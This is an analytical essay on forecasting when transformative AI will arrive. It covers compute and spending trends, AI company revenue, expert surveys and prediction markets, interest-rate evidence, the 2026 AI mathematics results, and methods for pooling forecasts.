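The spending forecasts suggest something in between. If a gigawatt of capacity costs about $40 billion including buildings and power, the consensus spending from 2026 to 2030 would buy about 135 gigawatts, even if all of it went to AI. The capacity forecast in Europe 2031 would cost nearly $14 trillion. With 135 gigawatts of new capacity and chips that improve by 30% a year, computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year until 2030, well below today's threefold.

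### Nesov's estimates and how they have changed

In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of short posts, Nesov argued from the cost of a single training system that the chance per unit of time of reaching transformative AI falls after 2027–2029 if it hasn't arrived by then. In 2025 he estimated that the computers at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. The cost of the largest system was growing 2.35-fold a year, which implied $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought $140 billion was borderline plausible and $770 billion was out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take until 2050.

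The date depends a lot on the growth rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading system had grown only 1.9-fold a year. If that growth continued, the leading system in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. A $770 billion system would arrive in 2032, two years later than on Nesov's trend.

Nesov has since predicted a milder slowdown. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, from mid-2026, he expects the compute for a model's first and usually largest stage of training to grow almost fourfold a year until 2028, then about 2.2-fold a year until 2031. That compute would then be about a third of what the 3.55-fold trend implies for 2031. If growth stayed at 2.2-fold, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about ten years instead of 22.

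He assumes that the leading companies will each have about 40 gigawatts in 2030 and use 11 of them to train a 2031 model. Abilene has a capacity of about one gigawatt. At Abilene's price per gigawatt, the computers for that model would cost around $275 billion. That is much less than $770 billion, partly because newer chips do more with the same power. On his figures, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips does about two and a half times as many training calculations as a gigawatt of the previous generation.

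Even this may be optimistic for the next two years. He expects a 2028 model to train on 3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's list of planned data centres runs to May 2028, and the largest, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 gigawatts. Companies would have to spread a training run over several sites or use less power.

### Whether customers will pay for it

In the first half of 2026, money looked like the smaller problem. Wiblin calculated in July that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at a rate of eightfold a year and was on track to exceed $200 billion by December. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, so its growth didn't come from selling at a loss. According to 80,000 Hours, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of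 2026.

OpenAI's growth weakened in the autumn, with annualised revenue flat at about $50 billion for two months. Anthropic would therefore need about $150 billion by itself for the combined total to reach Wiblin's $200 billion. The $70 billion figure that circulated for OpenAI in September had included partners' sales in full, as Axios (October 2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, so the apparent drop to $50 billion came from a difference in accounting.

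Two flat months are also a short period. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, by The Next Web (November 2026), puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier. That growth is still in line with the long-run trend, though well below the spring's rate. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. That is about as much as its annualised revenue.

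The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have other income, but their spending is approaching a limit too. Epoch AI found that their operating cash flow grows by only 23% a year, and that on current trends capital spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Investors will probably accept this for longer if AI revenue keeps tripling than if it stalls.

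At the moment, though, suppliers are holding companies back more than investors are. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory-chip capacity, so that share can't grow much further either (cited in Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). The IEA also lists shortages of power equipment and of chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, among the limits on growth.

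### What a slowdown does to the yearly chance

The argument so far supports slower growth in the inputs. To illustrate the effect on the hazard, a hypothetical forecaster measures the remaining distance to the milestone in tenfold increases in effective compute. She gives each of the next ten increases an 8% chance of being the one that reaches the milestone, which leaves a 20% chance that ten aren't enough.

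Today, computing power and the efficiency of methods each grow about threefold a year, for a combined increase of roughly tenfold. By the end of 2030, she will have used up four of the ten tenfold increases and have 68% of her probability left. If that pace continued, the hazard for 2031 would be 8% divided by 68%, or about 12%. If computing power instead grows only 1.5-fold that year and methods 1.7-fold, together they make about 0.4 of a tenfold increase, and the hazard is 3.2% divided by 68%, or about 5%. That is less than half the 2030 hazard of 10.5%.

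That result depends on her not knowing how far away the milestone is. If AI in 2030 is so good that she expects to need at most two more tenfold increases, with the chance spread evenly over them, the hazard is 0.4 divided by 2, or 20%, in the first slow year and 33% in the third. Progress has slowed just as much, but the hazard in each of those years is higher than in any year before the slowdown. Todd also allows for this in his middle scenario, where AI is already close by 2029 and an automated coder still arrives in the early 2030s.

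His rough probabilities, which assume no major pause, also imply a smaller fall than his argument might suggest. He gives 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower path on which it arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If "the next few years" ends with 2029, the hazard averages about 15% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. If it ends with 2030, the hazard rises slightly afterwards, from about 11% to 13%. He says the numbers can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, so they can't settle whether the hazard falls after about 2030, but any large fall they imply comes after 2035.

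### What could make up for the lost computing power

If growth in computing power drops from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, methods would have to become six times as efficient each year, instead of three, to keep the overall pace. Researchers would have to achieve this while their supply of computers for experiments was also growing more slowly.

Nesov doubts that even the threefold gains compound from year to year, because many improvements help only with the models or tests of their time. He compares them to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. The farm's total harvest has not grown a thousandfold. He cites a fivefold gain over six years, or 1.3-fold a year, from lasting improvements to the basic design of language models. A reader replied with measurements in which gains had compounded for at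 least three years, some at about fourfold a year, so 1.3 is probably too low.

Competition could make chips cheaper by removing Nvidia's profit margin, a large part of what a training system costs, but this would help only once. Nesov calculates that removing the whole margin would save less than three of the 22 years in his original estimate. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, so computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. After 20 years, that would give almost nine times as much computing power, but it would make little difference in the early 2030s.

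The slowdown would also take time to show, because companies need a year or more to learn to use new computers well and can find improvements on the computers they already have. A commenter on the same post thought that if growth in computing power dropped sharply by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

The strongest reason to doubt a large fall is AI's contribution to AI research. If AI doubled the slow pace in the example, the hazard for 2031 would be about 9% instead of 5%, close to the 10.5% for 2030. METR's central estimate suggests that AI has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic.

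A forecaster might reply that it would be wrong to count on the whole doubling, because Anthropic achieved it while its supply of computers was growing fast. Researchers who have to wait for experiments gain less from quick assistants. And if there is still no automated coder in 2031, several years of AI assistance will not have been enough to produce one, which should lower the forecaster's estimate of how much that assistance helps. A chance between 5% and 9% seems reasonable for this example.

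### If commercial success postpones the slowdown

Revenue from customers could also pay for more growth. Starting from $100 billion in October 2026, the leading companies' revenue would reach $1 trillion in early 2028 if it kept growing 5.5-fold a year, in late 2028 if it tripled each year, and in early 2030 if it doubled each year. TSMC's capital spending totaled only $150 billion over the past five years, so AI companies with $1 trillion in revenue could pay for many more chip factories.

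The factories would still take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to two years for an ordinary data centre, two to three for a very large one with its own power plant, and four to five for an advanced chip factory built from scratch. Every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait. On this estimate, a company that would otherwise have had $1 trillion worth of computers around 2030 would get them around 2035.

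A revenue boom in late 2028 would therefore lead to new factories in about 2033, unless chipmakers had started building earlier because they expected the demand. Growth would probably slow around 2030 and then speed up in the mid-2030s. This is one of the few reasons a forecaster could give for expecting a second peak at a particular time, but it requires AI to be worth trillions of dollars a year and still fall short of the milestone.

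Predictions of a slowdown have so far tended to be too early. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, but it has recently grown about threefold a year. At the start of 2026, the four companies Fitzgerald follows planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by October the figure was $720–740 billion. This is a reason to also work through the example with the slowdown in 2034 instead of 2031.

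| | Slowdown from 2031 | Slowdown from 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard in 2030 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Hazard in 2031 | 5% | 12% |
| Hazard in 2033 | 5% | 15% |
| Hazard in 2034 | 5% | 7% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2033 | 42% | 56% |
| Median | mid-2036 | early 2033 |

The three extra years of fast growth make the hazard two to three times as high in 2031–2033 and bring the median forward by more than three years. A forecaster who thinks the two dates equally likely should expect a hazard of 8% in 2031, rising to 10% in 2033 and dropping to about 6% in 2034. The hazard still falls, but later and less steeply than if she were sure growth would slow in 2031.

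## Assessing the longer forecasts

Slower growth in computing power is only one reason to expect a late date. Some of the best-known long forecasts are survey answers given without reasons, and their value depends on what was asked and when. Others come from people who think AI still lacks abilities that nobody knows how to train. Readers can compare their arguments with what AI has done since, including a good deal in the autumn of 2026.

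### Where 2047 and 2116 come from

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, reviewed the forecasts available early in the year. From what it described as the most recent large survey of experts, it took medians of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both numbers are correct, but the answers date from October 2023, according to the abstract of the article RAND cites, the October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers surveyed therefore replied before the first reasoning models, and long before AI agents could finish a day's programming.

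A newer round of the survey took place in December 2024. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). They had apparently still not appeared when RAND wrote.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey. The researchers emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50. Replies came from 2,778 people, or 15% of the 18,459 working addresses. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. On another question, 774 estimated when machines would be able to perform every occupation better and more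 cheaply. Both questions included an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. People who think the milestone will never come strongly affect this average. If 30% of respondents said "never", the other 70% would have to give an average probability of 71% for the combined curve to reach 50%.

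On the same curve, the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of next year, 2027, and then a chance of about 3% in each year until 2047 if it hasn't already arrived. Newspapers would still describe this forecast as "decades away".

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

An AI that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. The forecast date for full automation of labour should therefore be the same as, or close to, the date for high-level machine intelligence. In all three rounds up to 2023, the date for full automation was far later.

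| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 round had only 352 respondents, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), but it produced the same contradiction.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question's wording excluded deployment. Some respondents may have considered it anyway. Grace and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, and another is that "occupations" brings physical work to mind more than "tasks" does, but they don't know which is right.

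The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the natural and social sciences, with 77. The computing and mathematics answers were poor guesses, since AI has advanced fastest in those fields.

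The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI being able to do every task, and their combined median was 17 years away, or 2040. The other half gave the chance of this happening within a fixed number of years, and their median was 34 years away, or 2057. The published 2047 gives the two formats equal weight. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected the milestone 11 years earlier than the rest.

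A reader could fairly quote this survey for any date from 2040 to 2116. The median for every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in 14 months. The survey does show that most AI researchers in 2023 did not expect human-level AI within a few years, and that they disagreed widely. It is weak evidence about the right date for someone forecasting in December 2026.

### What panels and platforms expect now

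The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has newer forecasts. It regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the person.

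The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure is a median only on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% around 2057, when the chance on that assumption is 62.5%. The overall chance by 2039 is about 20%. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

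The same experts thought AI might transform the world sooner. On a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, they gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of being at least as important as agriculture by 2040, compared with a 20% chance of AGI by about the same time. These estimates are consistent if AI can change civilisation before it beats professionals in every occupation. The gap between them also makes 2050 a poor guide to when the panel thinks the world will change.

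The panel's short-range forecasts were too slow. Its experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview while the poll was still open. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, which would take less than six months if the horizon doubled every four months.

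This doesn't prove that a forecast of 2050 is too late. A panelist could underestimate AI's progress on coding tests and still be right that AI will take decades to master every profession. But she can't defend 2050 by extrapolating from progress she underestimated.

Superforecasters' AGI timelines have also shortened considerably. In a 2022 tournament described by Hadshar and the institute, they gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 21% chance by 2050. Their 2026 answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047, though the definitions differ.

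Forecasts on the site Metaculus are much earlier. Barnett (2020) wrote its main question on the subject, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In October 2025 the median answer was October 2033. By mid-2026, with about 1,900 forecasters, the median was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The criteria include a test of robotics, so the bar isn't especially low.

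Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and people who find AGI plausible are probably more likely to spend time on the question. They also have little to gain from accuracy, because the question may stay open until 2199. Self-selection doesn't always make forecasts worse, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a self-selected group in which 90% expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and found that the group's median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert forecast and found that every group had moved its dates earlier and none looked especially reliable.

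### What interest rates imply

Unlike survey respondents, bond investors lose money when they are wrong. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that low long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) showed that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, and even less if they expect to die. If enough investors held either belief, they would demand a high return for lending.

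In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the expected growth of consumption. If impatience is 1% a year and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If every investor were sure that growth would jump to 30% a year at the start of 2031, the rate on a ten-year bond today would be nearly 20%. No government pays close to that, so investors clearly don't hold that belief.

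A one-in-five chance of the same jump is much harder to detect in interest rates. In this model it raises the ten-year rate from 3% to about 4.8%, and the thirty-year rate to only 3.7%. An extra dollar matters little to someone who has become enormously rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on the 80% of cases in which growth stays ordinary. The effect is smaller still if AI causes a milder boom. The 35 people who forecast world growth on Metaculus expected it to be 7.4% a year five years after AGI. A one-in-five chance of growth at that rate would add about 0.6 percentage points to the ten-year rate. By comparison, real yields on ten-year American bonds rose by about three points between 2021 and 2023, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

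Critics also question whether investors have thought about AGI. An efficient market would reflect the best available forecast, but someone convinced that AGI is near can't easily correct the price. She might have to hold a losing position for years, and her winnings would be useless if AI killed everyone. Another objection is that workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push interest rates down. The theory is also about consumption, which could lag far behind what AI can do.

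Other investors are spending as if they expect a great deal from AI. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because investors have money at stake. But data centres can pay off without AGI. Wiblin thinks the industry could become profitable if present trends continued for another couple of years. Together, bond prices and data-centre spending suggest that investors expect AI to be very valuable but are not confident that it will transform growth within a few years. That is compatible with Ord's one-in-five chance within five years, but hard to reconcile with most investors believing the two-year predictions.

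### Reasons to expect a long wait

Few survey respondents or investors explain their numbers, so the arguments for late dates have to come from individuals. Wiblin gives four reasons why AGI could be 15 to 25 years away, although in 2026 he moved his own dates earlier by about a year. Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can run research without people. Current models may lack abilities that present methods can't easily train, such as learning from a few examples. Practice on tasks with checkable answers may do little for other kinds of work. Even fully automated research might go only about twice as fast if it had to wait for computing power.

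Ord's case for a median of 2038 overlaps with this. According to 80000_Hours' summary of his July interview, AI keeps going from poor to nearly perfect scores on a benchmark, and then people notice an ability that the benchmark left out. There could be one more layer of ability to master, or ten, and nobody can tell which from how steeply scores rise on the current test.

The forecast depends heavily on how many layers remain. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. If the remaining layers each took two years, one after another, AGI would arrive in late 2028 with one layer left and in late 2046 with ten. A forecaster who thought every number from one to ten equally likely would have a median between late 2036 and late 2038. That is close to Ord's date, though he doesn't derive it this way.

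But several layers will probably fall at the same time. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Over much the same period, AI overtook professionals on the well-specified office tasks in GDPval. If three layers can fall at once, ten layers take about seven years instead of twenty.

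It also isn't clear that AI needs every layer. Wiblin asks whether automating research takes the insight of a star researcher, or whether a huge number of fast, merely competent AIs would be enough. Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgment. Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had chosen the wrong one, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. The figures are rough because AI graders scored both sets, but they suggest that Mythos can catch some mistakes and can't yet replace the people who set the direction.

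The argument about checkable tasks is the strongest of these, and Wiblin agrees. Reinforcement learning needs a quick way to tell which attempts succeeded, and most work doesn't provide one. Ord gives the example of a café. To learn to run one this way, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. A chief executive may not find out for years whether a decision was right, and sometimes never does.

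The key question is how far AI's skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work, and Wiblin says nobody outside the AI companies knows. He thinks AI's handling of messy work went from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". In the AI Village, a project that gives models real tasks to carry out, models raised $2,000 for charity and got 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Earlier models forgot what they were doing. The jump in AI's performance on freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index shows more carry-over, although freelance projects come with a clear brief.

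Other forecasters think AI needs breakthroughs that no one has made. In 2025, Erdil argued for 2045 by comparing AI's gains in ability with its growth in computing power. Over a decade, training compute had grown enormously, while AI had gained a handful of major abilities, such as playing games and using language. He argued that AI would need several more to do a remote worker's job, including the ability to pursue a goal coherently for weeks, and that companies could multiply their computing power only a few more times before it became too expensive. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines.

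Events since then have weakened this argument. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he called them a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin points out that more training had been enough, with no visible progress on supposed obstacles such as learning on the job. So AI doesn't necessarily need a new idea to gain an ability it lacks, though it still might for the abilities that remain.

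### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics offered a test of whether AI can have new ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. It worked methodically through the possible approaches until it succeeded with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Ord found this impressive, but said in July that the harder parts of mathematics are choosing which questions are interesting and inventing new concepts, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. He said AI had not shown that kind of creativity. Wiblin said he would change his mind if models began to have sudden insights that recast a whole problem.

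Much stronger results followed within months. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

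On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and is another of the Millennium problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

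Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for minimum spanning trees three days after Alpöge. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network. The algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three verified, simplified and clarified them.

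Almost nobody had expected this so soon. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers predicted that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem in 2050, and in the December 2024 round they changed the date to about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. On a question that Metaculus opened in 2024, the median forecast in mid-2026 was December 2035, but it came from only 17 forecasters, and the question required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

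The size of this error is a reason to distrust the survey's other dates, but not to move them all a quarter of a century earlier. The 2023 respondents expected AI to wire a new house ten years before it solved a Millennium problem. They got the order wrong as well as the speed. A milestone that covers every task isn't reached until AI can do the last of them, and fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how long wiring will take.

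The spanning-tree algorithm is stronger evidence for Ord's argument than the more famous proof, because the ideas behind the algorithm came from the AI. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the proof, though Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It is no longer plausible that language models can only rearrange what people already know, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

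But people still chose the questions. Mathematicians had named the Riemann hypothesis as important long before computers existed, and OpenAI supplied the list of 4,000 problems. None of these results shows an AI founding a new branch of mathematics, or deciding which unasked question deserves a decade of work. Mathematicians may need years to find out whether the new proofs contain concepts that lead to as much further work as Shannon's did. Ord also expects automated proof to push mathematicians towards choosing questions and building theories, as calculators and algebra software pushed them towards other work, but he allows that AI may take over those tasks too.

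The results barely weaken the argument about checkable tasks, because no field is easier to check than mathematics. Even there, the model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it received. That is an excellent result when a computer or a mathematician can identify the successes, but a company choosing a strategy has no way to tell which of the model's suggestions are good.

Suppose that before the autumn a forecaster gave a 30% chance that AI couldn't have original ideas, a 40% chance that it had no way to learn uncheckable skills, and a 30% chance that it lacked nothing important. She thought results like these had a 5% chance of appearing in 2026 if AI couldn't have original ideas, and a 20% chance otherwise. After seeing the results, she should lower the chance that AI can't have original ideas to about 10%, and raise the chance that it has no way to learn uncheckable skills to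 about 52% and the chance that it lacks nothing important to about 39%.

Her total weight on some serious obstacle falls only from 70% to about 61%, because much of the weight she takes off the originality argument moves to the argument about uncheckable skills. To lower the total further, she needs evidence from work that can't be checked against known answers. So far that evidence, such as the evaluations that AI designed for METR, is mostly discouraging.

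## Combining short and long forecasts into one distribution

The events of 2026 weakened some arguments for late dates but had little effect on others, so a careful forecaster can't dismiss either the short or the long forecasts. She still needs a single set of probabilities to plan with, so she has to decide how much to trust each source and how to combine their numbers.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

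Writing for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should have "broad timelines", a distribution spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. His main reason is that intelligent, well-informed people still disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that the people who disagree with her are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly than she is, but an equally good judge would be doing so half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

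Ord adds that many of these experts are very uncertain themselves. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. His own interval runs from 3 years to 100.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the questions they put to their panel, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. An outsider who trusts the experts equally should therefore have a forecast with about twice the variance of a typical expert's, or a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

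Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the same model, yet in August the dates by which they were 90% sure an automated coder would exist were 40 years apart.

One reply to Ord is that the people who disagree are not equally informed. Someone who has spent weeks with unreleased models knows things that a professor who last tried a chatbot in 2024 doesn't. But this only reduces how much the better-informed forecaster should widen her distribution. If she gives a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, a rival gives 5%, and she weights her own forecast four times as heavily, her combined figure is 33%. To stay close to 40%, she would have to give the rival's forecast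 almost no weight.

Forecasters who disagree can also converge suddenly. In November, Lifland and colleagues all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. But they are one small group, and they still disagreed about how soon top-expert-dominating AI would arrive.

A wide distribution can still put most of its probability on early dates. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 had an 80% interval more than 20 years wide, but it put 63% of the probability before January 2033. Ord's argument supports the width of his distribution but not his median of 2038, which depends on his separate doubts about what AI can learn to do.

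People who combine views informally may end up following whoever they spoke to last. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate between Tsvi and his colleague Abram, Abram says his median for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Tsvi and less than ten years away after he talks with Kokotajlo. Writing down a weight for each person's view would at least stop the order of the conversations from deciding the result.

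### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Statisticians call combining probabilities "pooling". *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose three weather models give a hurricane 10%, 25% and 70% chances of hitting Miami. She trusts the models equally, and the governor wants one number.

Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities, which gives the hurricane a 35% chance. Logarithmic pooling gives it a 31% chance. This method raises each probability to the power of its source's weight, multiplies the results for each outcome, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. With equal weights, that means taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome before rescaling.

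The same methods work for a forecast over several periods. Suppose three invented sources give these probabilities for one milestone.

| | By the end of 2028 | 2029 to 2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Source B | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| Source C | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 19% | 29% | 52% |
| Linear pool, weights of 50/30/20 | 25% | 31% | 44% |
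| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 15% | 32% | 53% |

For the first period, the equal linear pool is (40 + 12 + 5) / 3, or 19%. The logarithmic pool starts from the cube root of 40 × 12 × 5, which is 13.4. The cube roots for the other two periods are 28.5 and 46.9. The three roots add up to 88.8, so dividing each by 0.888 gives 15%, 32% and 53%.

Source A's 40% for the first period is the minority view, but it contributes 13 points to the linear pool, so the total can't drop below that whatever probabilities B and C give. Logarithmic pooling gives a confident sceptic much more influence. If C cut its figure for the first period from 5% to 0.1% and moved the difference to the second, the linear pool would drop from 19% to 17%, but the logarithmic pool would drop from 15% to under 5%. Similarly, a source that was nearly certain of early arrival could remove most of the probability of late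 arrival from the logarithmic pool.

The logarithmic result also depends on how the forecaster divides up the future. If she pools only two outcomes, arrival by the end of 2028 and no arrival by then, the chance of early arrival is 14.4% instead of 15.1%. Linear pooling gives 19% either way, because it uses only the sources' probabilities for that period.

A bigger difference for timelines is how the two methods treat disagreement. Take two lognormal forecasts with the same spread (σ = 1) and median waits of 4 and 25 years. Both pools have a median of 10 years, but the linear pool's 80% interval runs from 1.7 to 59 years, while the logarithmic pool's runs from 2.8 to 36. Relative to its median, the logarithmic pool is exactly as wide as each original forecast, and it would be no wider if their medians were a century apart. Anyone who accepts Ord's argument that disagreement should widen a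 distribution has a reason to prefer linear pooling.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real-world data, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. Simple averaging often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit past data too closely.

Neyman and Roughgarden show that the two methods also correspond to different ways of scoring forecasts. Linear pooling goes with the quadratic score, which treats 1% and 0.1% as nearly the same, and logarithmic pooling goes with the logarithmic score, which treats them as very different. If the sources disagree, each pool is certain to score better on its own measure than its sources do on average. In the table, the logarithmic pool gives each period about 13% more probability than the geometric mean of the three sources, so its logarithmic score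 beats their average by the same amount whichever period turns out to be right. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) therefore recommends choosing a method to suit the context.

With linear pooling, the response to new evidence depends on whether the sources are updated before or after averaging. Suppose a laboratory result appears that all three sources consider twice as likely if the milestone will arrive by the end of 2028 as if it won't. Updating each source and then averaging gives a 29% chance of arrival in that period, while averaging first and then updating gives 32%. The 32% figure is right if each weight is the probability that its source is the sound one, because source A gave the result the highest probability and should therefore gain weight. The logarithmic pool gives 26% in either order.

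For AI timelines, linear pooling seems the better default. Logarithmic pooling amounts to averaging the sources' evidence, which makes sense if a forecaster who writes 0.1% has much stronger evidence than one who writes 5%. Nobody has shown that kind of precision about a milestone that has never occurred. The logarithmic pool is still a useful check, because if it differs a lot from the linear pool, some source has given an extreme number, and the reason for it is worth investigating.

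### Why averaging the medians misleads

Averaging the sources' median dates does not generally give the median of their combined distribution. Source A's median is around the end of 2030, if its 35% for 2029 to 2035 is spread evenly. If B's median is the end of 2038 and C's is the end of 2060, the average of the three is about 2043. But the equal linear pool reaches 48% by the end of 2035, so its median is about 2037.

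The average is six years later because C's distant median shifts it so much. If C's median were 2100 instead, the average would move to 2056, while the pool's median would stay at about 2037. A source that put the chance of the milestone ever arriving below 50% would have no median to average.

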